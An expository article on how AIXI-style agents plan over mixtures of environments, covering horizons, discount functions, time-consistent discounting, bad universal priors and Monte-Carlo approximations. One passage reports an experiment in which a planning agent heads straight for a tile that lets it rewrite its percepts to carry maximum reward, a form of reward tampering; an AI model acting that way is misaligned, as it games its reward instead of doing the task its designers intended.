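# The choice of horizon and discounting in agents that maximise expected utility over a mixture of environments

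## How an agent plans over a mixture of environments, and where the horizon enters

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it does not know in advance. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and set it out at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). The model combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory finds the best course of action for an agent that already knows the probabilities of all outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue by weighing the programs that could have produced it. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, so researchers treat it as an idealised standard for good behaviour when computing power is unlimited.

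The model does not specify how much of the future counts. An agent that adds up rewards must stop adding at some point, give later rewards less weight, or find some way to compare infinite sums. Two agents with the same beliefs can act differently because their designers chose different options.

### The interaction cycle

An agent and its environment take turns. At each step k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

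The history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. An environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Percepts may depend on anything in the past, but not on future actions.

This setting is more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Most work in that field assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Hutter drops this assumption and treats the whole history as the state. The history keeps growing, so the agent never encounters the same state twice and cannot learn by revisiting one.

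Some assumptions simplify the mathematics. The agent has finitely many actions and percepts, so a best action exists when the planning period is finite. Rewards are bounded, and Leike scales them to lie between 0 and 1.

An agent that knows the true environment, written μ, has nothing to learn and only has to plan. Hutter calls it AIμ; we call it the informed agent. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on a browser implementation of such agents, uses it as the benchmark for agents that have to learn which environment they are in.

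### Mixtures, and AIXI as the largest of them

An agent without that knowledge starts from a class of candidate environments and a prior weight w(ν) for each candidate ν. The weights add up to one and express how strongly the agent believes in each candidate. Its prediction for the next percept e, after history h and action a, is the weighted sum

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | h, a)

over all ν in the class. This sum is the mixture, ξ. After each percept the agent corrects the weights by Bayes' rule:

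new w(ν) = old w(ν) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Candidates that gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose an agent can pull lever A or lever B. Lever A always pays 0.55. Lever B pays either 1 or 0, and the agent considers two possible environments, a generous one in which B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a stingy one in which that probability is 0.1. Each starts with weight 0.5, so under the mixture B pays 1 with probability 0.5. If the agent pulls B and receives 1, the generous environment's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. The probability that B pays 1 again is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If B pays 0 instead, the weight drops to 0.1 and the probability to 0.18. Pulling A leaves the weights unchanged, because it produces the same percept in both environments.

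If a candidate environment gave probability zero to what actually happened, its weight falls to zero and stays there. An environment with prior weight zero also stays at zero whatever the agent sees, even if it is the true one. This is a reason to use a very large class of environments. AIXI uses the largest class that the theory can handle, which is all computable environments, and gives each a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer produce it. A string of a million zeros has a low K, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

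Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Hutter justifies the scheme by Occam's razor, tempered by the older principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the data. A theorem of Solomonoff's also supports it. For binary sequences with a computable distribution μ, the expected squared gap between the mixture's prediction and the true probability, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 · K(μ) plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared gap must shrink towards zero.

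Hutter extends the convergence result to agents. The mixture's predictions become accurate along the history the agent actually produces, but they may remain inaccurate about actions it never tries.

K is not computable and can only be approximated from above. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in AIXI's mixture may add up to less than one, which makes the mixture a semimeasure.

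### Planning up to a last step

The mixture is itself a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts, and so it is itself an environment. The agent can therefore plan in ξ exactly as the informed agent plans in μ. Let m be the last step whose reward counts, and let V(h) be the highest expected sum of rewards from the step after history h up to step m. Then

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · (r + V(hae))

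where r is the reward contained in e, hae is the history extended by one cycle, and V equals 0 once step m has passed. For each action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow, adding to each immediate reward the best that it could still obtain afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest average. Writing the recursion out in full from step k gives an alternating chain:

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

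The first max and sum run over aₖ and eₖ, and the last run over aₘ and eₘ. The agent performs the aₖ that attains the first maximum. The maxima and sums must stay in this order because each later action may depend on the percepts before it. The result is a branching plan called an expectimax tree.

The two levers give a tree small enough to work through by hand. Let m = 2.

| First pull | It pays | Probability | Best second pull | Expected total |
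|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1 | A (0.55 against 0.50 for B) | 1.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | B (0.82 against 0.55 for A) | 1.82 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | A (0.55 against 0.18 for B) | 0.55 |

Starting with A is worth 1.10. Starting with B is worth 0.5 × 1.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185, so the agent pulls B, although A has the higher expected reward on the first pull. B is worth more because the second maximisation can use what the agent learns from pulling it. The formula contains no separate bonus for exploring.

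With m = 1, the second half of the tree disappears. The levers and the agent's beliefs are the same as before, but A is now worth 0.55 and B 0.50, so the agent pulls A.

An informed agent, which knows which environment it is in, would do better. In the generous environment it pulls B twice and expects 1.80, and in the stingy one it pulls A twice and collects 1.10. The weighted mean is 1.45, which is 0.265 more than the 1.185 expected by the agent with the mixture, because that agent doesn't know which environment is real. Leike proves more generally that the best value attainable in a mixture never exceeds the weighted mean of the values that informed agents attain in its components.

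In the formula, m is the step at which the alternation of max and Σ stops. Hutter writes it as mₖ, because the last step may depend on the current step k, and he calls the number of steps counted, mₖ − k + 1, the horizon. How much the horizon matters depends on the task. If an agent's actions are only guesses at the next bit of a sequence, they cannot influence later bits, so the informed agent makes the same guess for every m. The horizon matters far more in chess. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that counts one step ahead assigns the same value to most of its moves. Hutter expects such an agent to play very badly even with a finer reward, such as a count of the pieces on the board.

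Hutter concluded that "the only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI "lies in the choice of the horizon function". He was unsure how much this choice matters. He wrote that a sufficiently large and simple m might be enough for all purposes, or that the choice might be a central question for planning in any AI system.

Later work gives reason to doubt that the horizon m is the only arbitrary choice with large effects. The length of the shortest program depends on the choice of universal computer, which Hutter counted among the unimportant details. Leike shows that an unlucky choice can make the agent misbehave drastically. Aslanides reports the strongest such result, a 2015 theorem by Leike and Hutter. For any computable policy and any positive threshold, there is a prior that still gives some weight to every environment in the class, but under which following that policy is the uniquely best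 action for as long as its expected value stays above the threshold. The prior is thus a second arbitrary choice with large effects. Fixing it would still leave m undetermined, because a mixture specifies how likely each future is but not how many of its steps to add up.

### Discounted value

A last step is an abrupt way to limit the future: reward counts fully at step m and not at all at step m+1. A discount function is more general. It assigns a weight γₖ ≥ 0 to every step k, and the weights must have a finite sum. Write Γₖ for the weight still to come at step k:

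Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …

The value of a policy at step k, in a given environment and after a given history, is then the expectation of

(γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …) / Γₖ

with the convention that the value is 0 when no weight remains. This is Leike's definition. To plan with it, the agent replaces the plain sum of rewards in the expectimax chain by the weighted one and lets m go to infinity. The finite total of the weights, together with the limits on reward, ensures that this limit exists.

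Dividing by Γₖ does not affect which action the agent chooses, because the divisor is the same for every action available at step k. The division makes values at different ages comparable. The remaining weights shrink as the agent ages, and values would shrink with them if they were not divided by Γₖ. The division also makes value a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards do.

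A fixed lifetime of m steps is the special case in which γₖ is 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. Γₖ is then m − k + 1, the number of steps left, and value is the average reward over those steps. In the lever example with m = 2, the two opening moves have values of 0.55 and 0.5925, half the totals found above.

Suppose the first pull has weight 1 and the second has weight g, between 0 and 1. Opening with A is worth 0.55 + 0.55g before division, and opening with B is worth 0.50 + 0.685g. The two are equal at g ≈ 0.37, so the agent opens with the safe lever, A, if g is lower than this and with the uncertain lever, B, if g is higher. A smooth discount function has no last step. The nearest substitute is the effective horizon, which is the number of steps ahead needed to cover a stated share of the remaining weight.

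### The delayed prize

In the lever example, the horizon and the agent's uncertainty both affect the agent's choice. The delayed prize is a simpler environment that isolates the effect of the horizon. It comes from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, where the payment at step k is (k−1)/k. This version shifts the payments by one step so that the first is not zero.

At each step, the agent can wait or take the prize. Waiting gives a reward of 0. Taking the prize at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 10/11 at step 10. The agent can take the prize only once, and every action afterwards gives a reward of 0. Each step of delay increases the reward for taking the prize, by 1/6 between steps 1 and 2 and by 1/110 between steps 9 and 10, but the reward never reaches 1.

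This environment is deterministic and the agent knows its rules, so it is an informed agent. It only has to decide at which step to take the prize, and that choice depends entirely on how it weights future reward.

The literature offers several ways to count future rewards. A designer can fix the last step whose reward counts, or let that step move forward as the agent ages. The designer can also give an infinite future full weight by letting m grow without limit or by comparing long-run averages. Discount functions range from weights that fall by a constant factor at each step to weights that fall so slowly that the agent looks further ahead as it ages. The most radical proposal replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for each complete history.

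## How a fixed lifetime changes the actions chosen

At step k, an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps has n = m − k + 1 steps left. The smaller n is, the less the agent can gain by giving up reward now for a chance of more later.

### When one trial is worth its cost

Suppose an agent can choose between two arms. The known arm pays 0.5 at every step. The agent has never tried the other arm, and assigns probability w that it always pays 1 and probability 1 − w that it always pays 0. One pull shows which is true. If the arm pays, the agent stays with it, and if not, the agent goes back to the known arm.

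An agent that never tries the untested arm collects n/2 over its remaining n steps. An agent that tries it at once expects

w · n + (1 − w) · (n − 1)/2

The first term covers the case in which the arm gives a reward. In the other case, the agent receives nothing for one step and 0.5 at each of the remaining n − 1. The trial changes the expected total by (wn − (1 − w))/2, so it is worth making only if n is greater than (1 − w)/w. For w = 0.1, n must be greater than 9.

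| Steps left | Never trying the arm | Trying it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 54.55 |

Postponing the trial never helps. The known arm gives no information about the other one, so w stays the same while n shrinks. If the trial isn't worth making at step 1, the agent will never make it. With m = 8 and w = 0.1, if the other arm is good, the agent collects 4 instead of 8 and never learns that the arm is good.

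The informed agent needs no look-ahead here, because it can pull the better arm at every step. Hutter proves more generally that when an environment splits into independent episodes, the informed agent acts the same for every horizon that reaches the end of the current episode. Each pull of an arm is such an episode. The result does not carry over to an agent that is still learning, because what it learns in one episode is useful in all later ones.

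If w is 2⁻ᴷ, as in AIXI's prior, the threshold becomes 2ᴷ − 1 steps, which is 1,023 for K = 10 and about a million for K = 20. Doubling the lifetime makes it worthwhile to test a hypothesis one bit longer. Hutter has in mind an agent that lives for about 2³² cycles, roughly four billion. By this formula, such an agent would give up one step's reward to test a hypothesis of up to 32 bits, the length of four characters of plain text.

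These figures are an illustration, not a theorem about AIXI. Many programs may predict that the untested arm gives reward, and their weights add up. Other observations can raise w without the agent trying the arm. Hutter similarly notes that once the history contains enough information about the environment, the relevant quantity in his bounds is the environment's complexity given that history, which may be small.

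He also derives the same exponential from an example in which exactly one of N possible actions earns reward, where N is about 2ᴷ. Any policy that has to find this action by trial can fail up to N − 1 times. A lifetime much shorter than N may therefore end before the agent earns anything.

### Close to the last step

As n falls, the agent stops taking risks that it would have taken earlier. Let m = 100 and suppose that new arms with w = 0.1 appear from time to time. The agent tests any arm that appears by step 91, when 10 steps are left. At step 92 it is indifferent, and from step 93 it ignores new arms. At step 100 only the immediate reward counts, so it would pull an untested arm only if w were above 0.5.

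Actions that give up reward now for more later follow the same pattern. An action that lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises every later reward by 0.05 increases total reward only if more than 11 steps are left. If reward really does stop at step m, the agent is right to reject this action when fewer than 11 steps are left, because the later gains would not make up for the loss.

The timing of the last step can also determine what the agent does at the beginning. Hutter describes an agent that earns nothing on working days and 1 on each day of holiday. After k consecutive days of work, it may take k² days off. Because longer stretches of work earn disproportionately more holiday, the best plan for a lifetime of 110 days is to work for the first 10 days and take the other 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off gives only 72.

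The delayed prize is the extreme case. Its value at step k, k/(k+1), rises with every step, so an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps waits until step m to take it. For m = 10, it takes 10/11 at step 10. For m = 100, it collects nothing for 99 steps and then takes 100/101. The last 50 steps of waiting add only about 0.01, because the prize is already worth 50/51 at step 50.

A limited look-ahead has a comparable effect, making an agent's actions depend on how far away an outcome is. In one of Aslanides's experiments, an agent explores a maze in search of a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a tile that lets the agent alter itself so that all its percepts carry the maximum reward. The agent plans 6 steps ahead. It searches normally until the self-modification tile is within 6 steps, then heads straight for it.

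### Where one step of look-ahead is enough

In sequence prediction, the agent's guesses cannot influence later bits or what the agent learns. The agent receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward reveals the true bit either way. By contrast, pulling the known arm teaches the agent nothing about the untested arm.

Hutter shows that the informed agent maximises its expected total reward even if it considers only the next reward. The expected total over m steps is m minus the expected number of errors, and the agent minimises that number by choosing the more probable bit each time.

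The result for AIXI is less complete. Its mixture ranges over all environments, including many in which guesses do affect later percepts, so AIXI cannot assume that it is only predicting. Hutter analysed only the version that looks one step ahead, and only for deterministic computable sequences. He proved that this version makes at most about 2ᴷ errors, where K is the complexity of the sequence. Each error rules out at least one program of length up to about K, and there are only about 2ᴷ of these. He suspected that the true number is closer to K, since he could not construct a sequence that causes more errors than that. He left longer horizons open. He also rejected one-step planning as a general choice, because a single horizon function should serve every kind of problem, including those that need planning.

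### A prior that makes every policy optimal

In the untested-arm example, the prior weight w matters as much as the lifetime. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any finite lifetime m, there is a universal mixture (one that gives some weight to every environment in the class) under which every policy is optimal. An agent with this mixture has no reason to prefer one action to another, so its behaviour depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

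The construction starts from an ordinary universal computer and an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. On this computer, a program of length L contributes 2⁻ᴸ to the mixture. Leike and Hutter define a second computer that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. It flips the agent's action at step t only if the t-th bit of the mask is 1, and runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions as the first computer would.

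Every original program now exists in 2ᵐ copies of equal weight, one for each mask. If a program rewards action 0 but not action 1 at the first step, half of its copies reward action 1 instead, so the two actions look equally good. Whatever m actions the agent performs, the masks turn them into each possible sequence of m actions exactly once, so the probabilities of the first m percepts are the same for every course of action. Experience does not help, because each step has its own mask bit, which is independent of the earlier ones. After step m there are no more mask bits and actions affect the percepts again, but the agent no longer counts reward. For more than two actions, a cyclic shift replaces the flip.

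Leike and Hutter call this computer unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its design depends on m. The theorem no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the computer stays the same. They compare this to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors in m steps if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits. The theorem rules out any guarantee that covers every universal prior and every finite lifetime, but it is no evidence that ordinary priors make agents indifferent.

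By contrast, a corollary in the same paper shows that for a finite lifetime and any policy, there is a universal mixture under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones at every history the policy can produce up to step m. The proof uses the prior from the previous section, which makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from the chosen policy. A finite lifetime contains only finitely many histories, so the value threshold from that section can be set low enough to cover all of them.

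### Lifetimes and computing cost in practice

Sometimes the designer knows the agent's lifetime m, for example when a game has a maximum number of moves or an experiment ends on a set date. Hutter notes that m is then the correct horizon, since it makes the agent maximise exactly the reward it can receive.

Another reason to limit the horizon is to reduce computation. A full expectimax tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two percepts, it has about a million branches after 10 steps and about a trillion after 20.

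Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that a computer could run. They replaced the mixture of all computable environments with a mixture of models that predict each bit of the next percept from a limited number of recent bits. They also replaced the search of the full tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the model and samples more often from branches that have done well so far. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of steps searched.

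In theory, the agent could search all the remaining steps of its lifetime each time it chooses an action. Veness and colleagues found this infeasible even with sampling. They instead had the agent search a fixed number of steps ahead, as many as their computing resources allowed, so the end of the search moved one step later with each step the agent took. They tested the agent on small games and puzzles, and compared the tree search with a simpler planner that chooses only the first action and fills in the rest at random.

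| Domain | Steps searched | Average reward, tree search | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 9 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With enough experience and samples, the agent came close to the best possible score in all eight domains. It needed between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds of search per action. A horizon of two steps was enough for Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the agent makes only one move per round. This fits Hutter's result on independent episodes.

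Planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. It can listen usefully only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. Both planners looked 4 steps ahead, but the simpler one did not plan its later actions and lost reward on average. In most of the other domains, the two planners scored about the same. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest test problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning over several steps.

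The agent also played a version of Pacman in which it sees only its immediate surroundings. Searching 4 steps ahead, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each domain was tested with only one search length, so the results don't show how much a longer search would have helped.

The short search also limited exploration. By the formula for the untested arm, an agent that counts 4 steps tries the arm only if w is above 1/5, and one that counts 12 steps only if w is above 1/13. Veness and colleagues list this as one of the two main limitations of their method. Their search favours exploring only if the benefit arrives within the steps it covers, and proper exploration through planning takes too much computation unless the horizon is unrealistically small. They therefore forced the agent to take random actions, often at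 first and more rarely later. A later paper, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), improves the learning part of the agent but still defines AIXI with a finite look-ahead.

A long fixed lifetime is enough for good performance in some environments. Veness and colleagues prove this for environments with fixed rules that depend only on a limited stretch of recent history, and in which no action makes any situation permanently unreachable. If the agent plans over its whole lifetime in a mixture of such environments, its average reward approaches that of the informed agent as the lifetime grows. Early mistakes do no lasting harm in these environments, so the reward lost to them is averaged over more steps.

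### Short horizons when the model is wrong

A shorter horizon can also give better results when computing power is not a constraint. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model from data and then plan as if it were correct. The agents act in Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The study varied a discount factor γ, by which reward loses weight at each further step, instead of setting a last step. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The true goal had γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps, but the planner could use a lower value.

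Their explanation is overfitting, which means fitting a model too closely to a small sample. With γ = 0, the planner considers only immediate reward. If the rewards are known and each state has a single best immediate action, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on what the model predicts, so the planner has more ways to exploit errors in the model.

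Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost by planning with a low γ in an estimated model. The first part of the bound covers the loss from ignoring later reward, and it falls to zero as γ approaches the true value. The second covers the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as the data increase. An intermediate γ therefore minimises the bound, and this best value rises with more data. The bound explains this pattern better than it predicts the size of the loss. If the true γ is 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, but the first part alone is 90 when γ = 0.9.

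Their experiments confirmed the pattern. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. The best γ for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose with more data. They also tested tree search on a benchmark called RockSample, in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. Episodes last hundreds of steps, but among search depths of up to 20 steps, an intermediate depth gave the highest reward. The best depth was greater with 100,000 sampled futures per decision than with 5,000.

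Several later papers refine this account:

- Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty against overfitting.
- *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, depending on how much error the model accumulates around it.
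- *POMRL* (2022) finds again that more data lead to smaller losses and a longer best horizon.
- Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive bounds that take the structure of the environment into account. Their results suggest that short horizons may help especially when the agent cannot observe the full state.

The pattern also appears in recent systems that plan inside a learned simulation. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four test tasks. Compared with the system's standard horizon of 6 steps, a horizon of 20 reduced performance on three of the four tasks by 9 to 86 per cent and made planning take more than three times as long.

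With an accurate model, a shorter horizon cannot improve the result and may worsen it. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of an environment that limit how much is lost. One is how strongly actions affect the next state. If actions have no effect on it, planning ahead gains nothing, much as in sequence prediction.

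This evidence does not apply to exact AIXI. The agents in the 2015 experiments relied on a single estimated model and ignored the chance that it was wrong, whereas an agent that plans over a mixture accounts for that uncertainty. If it computes the plan exactly, planning for fewer steps than its true lifetime can never increase the total reward it expects under that mixture. The argument for short horizons applies to agents that approximate the mixture or the search, as every version of AIXI that can be run must do.

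### When nobody knows the lifetime

The main objection to a fixed lifetime is that designers seldom know it. Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it performs. The lifetime then depends on the agent's own actions, and no fixed m describes it correctly.

This can reverse the agent's choice. In the untested-arm example with w = 0.1 and 10 steps left, the trial was worth 5.05 against 5 for the known arm. If the operator switches the agent off after its first reward of zero, the trial is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. It is then worth making only if w is above 0.5, however long the agent could have run. An agent that plans with a fixed m = 10 and doesn't account for the switch-off in its beliefs still tries the untested arm.

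Setting m too small or too large harms the agent's performance. If m is too small, the agent stops exploring and investing too early. If it is still running after step m, all its actions have value 0, so the tie-breaking rule determines everything it does. If m is too large, the agent may stop running before it collects the reward it has been waiting for. In the delayed prize example, an agent that plans for 100 steps but runs for only 99 receives nothing.

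Hutter's example of a sufficiently large and simple lifetime m was 2^65,536. By the formula for the untested arm, an agent with this lifetime would test hypotheses of up to 65,536 bits. The same lifetime would make it wait 2^65,536 steps for the delayed prize, far longer than it could run.

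## Horizons that move with the agent, and plans that change

With a moving horizon, the designer does not need to know the agent's lifetime. The designer chooses a number h, and at step k the agent counts the rewards from step k to step k + h − 1. At step k + 1 it plans again, this time counting rewards up to step k + h.

Chess programs use a horizon that moves with the agent. They cannot search to the end of the game, so they look a fixed number of moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a rough estimate of who is winning, and play the best first move. After the opponent replies, they look the same number of moves ahead again. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls this a naive truncation that keeps the search tree reasonably small, and warns that it can produce agents that change their plans. Veness and colleagues used the same kind of horizon in their experiments.

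### The prize that the agent never takes

Let h = 2 in the delayed prize, where taking the prize at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1). The agent compares taking the prize now with taking it one step later.

| Current step | Reward for taking it now | Reward for taking it at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |

At step 1 the agent waits, intending to take the prize at step 2. At step 2 it also counts the reward at step 3, which is higher, so it waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never collects anything. It knew the rules from the start and has learned nothing new, so its plan changes only because the range of steps it counts has changed.

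Looking further ahead does not help. With h = 1,000, the agent plans at every step to take the prize 999 steps later, so it never takes it. With h = 1, it takes the prize immediately and receives 0.5, so the shortest moving horizon does best. An agent with a fixed lifetime also waits, but it takes the prize at its last step.

A horizon that grows with age has the same problem. Suppose that at step k the last counted step is 2k, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. At step 1 it plans to take the prize at step 2. At step 2 it plans to wait until step 4, and at step 3 until step 6. The planned date gets two steps later with every step that passes. The agent never takes the prize under any rule that always puts the last counted step after the current one.

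Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, call the two-step agent's behaviour an example of the worst that changing preferences can cause. They also note that programs with a constant horizon are widely used and that serious problems seem rare in games. They explain this by saying that few games reward postponement in this way, but they did not test the explanation.

An agent can also estimate what will happen after the last step it searches, as chess programs do, but this estimate can mislead it too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows this for agents that plan n steps ahead and use a model of their own behaviour to predict what they will do afterwards. In its example, playing "up" always gives a modest reward. Playing "down" gives nothing for n steps and then 1 at every step, provided the agent keeps playing "down". With an unlucky choice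 of universal computer, the agent starts with a stubborn belief that it will not keep playing "down". Its search covers only the n steps without reward, and it does not expect to collect the later rewards, so it plays "up" forever. An agent that plans over the whole future chooses its later actions instead of predicting them, so it does not need a belief about what it will do.

### A table of weights for every age

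To find out which rules make an agent change its mind, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use different weights at every age. They arrange the weights in an infinite table with one column for each age. The entry d(k, t), in column k and row t, is the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. At step k the agent maximises the expectation of

d(k, k) · rₖ + d(k, k+1) · rₖ₊₁ + d(k, k+2) · rₖ₊₂ + …

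The table below gives the first two columns for three rules. Geometric weights fall by a constant factor at each step, here one half. Hyperbolic weights are 1/(1 + κ · delay), here with κ = 1. A larger κ makes the agent less patient.

| Reward at step | Two-step horizon, age 1 | Two-step horizon, age 2 | Geometric, age 1 | Geometric, age 2 | Hyperbolic, age 1 | Hyperbolic, age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
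| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A table is time consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are best under all columns from any later history onwards. An agent with such a table carries out the plan it made at the start. A policy covers every possible history, so an agent that responds to new percepts is still following its plan. The definition therefore also suits a learning agent, which plans in its mixture.

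### When later plans agree with earlier ones

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem gives a simple test. A table is time consistent exactly when every column k is a positive multiple of column 1 over the steps from k onwards:

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k, with αₖ > 0

In the geometric columns above, every weight at age 2 is twice the weight at age 1, so they pass. In the hyperbolic columns, the ratio is 2 at step 2, 1.5 at step 3 and 1.33 at step 4, so they fail. The two-step horizon also fails, because step 3 has weight 0 at age 1 and weight 1 at age 2, and no multiple of 0 is 1.

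One direction of the proof is simple. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the order of the policies does not change.

For the other direction, suppose that column k is not a multiple of column 1. One possibility is that some step has a positive weight in one column and zero in the other. If the agent's only choice is whether to receive a reward at that step, one column favours the reward and the other is indifferent. Otherwise there are two steps, t₁ and a later t₂, for which the ratio of the weight at t₂ to the weight at t₁ differs between the columns. Lattimore and Hutter then construct an environment in which the agent chooses at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. A column favours the earlier reward exactly when r is greater than its ratio. If r lies halfway between the two ratios, the columns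 disagree. (If r comes out above 1, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the permitted range.)

In the hyperbolic columns, for example, the ratio for rewards at steps 2 and 3 is 2/3 at age 1 and 1/2 at age 2, so r is 7/12. At age 1, the reward of 7/12 at step 2 is worth 0.29 and the reward of 1 at step 3 is worth 0.33, so the agent plans to wait. At age 2, they are worth 0.58 and 0.50, so the agent takes the earlier one.

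By the theorem, a table is consistent if its weights depend only on the absolute time step, because column k is then column 1 without the rows that have passed. A fixed lifetime gives such weights, as does any sequence γₖ in the general definition of discounted value. Dividing by Γₖ, the weight still to come, keeps the table consistent because it only rescales each column. Every consistent table has this form, up to rescaling of its columns.

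An agent can therefore look further ahead as it ages without changing its plans. Power discounting, with weights t^−β for some β above 1, has this effect. The rule that counts rewards up to step 2k can make the agent change its plans, because it gives weight to steps that had zero weight in earlier columns.

### Weights that depend only on delay

Economists usually let the weight of a reward depend only on how far in the future it is. In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that geometric weights are the only consistent rule of this kind. He worked in continuous time, and Lattimore and Hutter derive the discrete version from their theorem.

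A reward n steps away has weight f(n). From step 2 onwards, column 2 contains f(0), f(1), f(2), …, while column 1 contains f(1), f(2), f(3), …. For column 2 to be α times column 1, f(n) must equal α · f(n+1) for every n. Each weight is then the previous one divided by α, so f(n) = f(0) · γⁿ with γ = 1/α. For the weights to have a finite sum, γ must be below 1.

People often do not choose in this way. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have 100 dollars immediately than 110 the next day. With geometric weights, the preference is the same at both times because it depends only on whether the daily γ is above 10/11.

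Hyperbolic weights can make an agent reverse its preference as time passes. With κ = 0.2 per day, 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 14.3 dollars now and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 15.3, so the agent prefers the larger sum. When the 100 dollars are available immediately, they are worth 100 and the 110 dollars a day later are worth 91.7, so the agent prefers the smaller sum. The preference switches when the smaller sum is 5 days away.

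*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) reports that experiments have found hyperbolic discounting in humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It also notes that human discount rates vary with the size of the reward, so a person who changes their mind about a million dollars may not change it about one dollar.

Fedus and colleagues present a possible justification for hyperbolic discounting, which Sozou published in 1998. An agent that may die before it collects a reward can weight each reward by its chance of surviving until then. If the risk of death per unit of time is constant and known, the weights are geometric. If the risk is constant but unknown, and the agent's belief about it is an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + κt).

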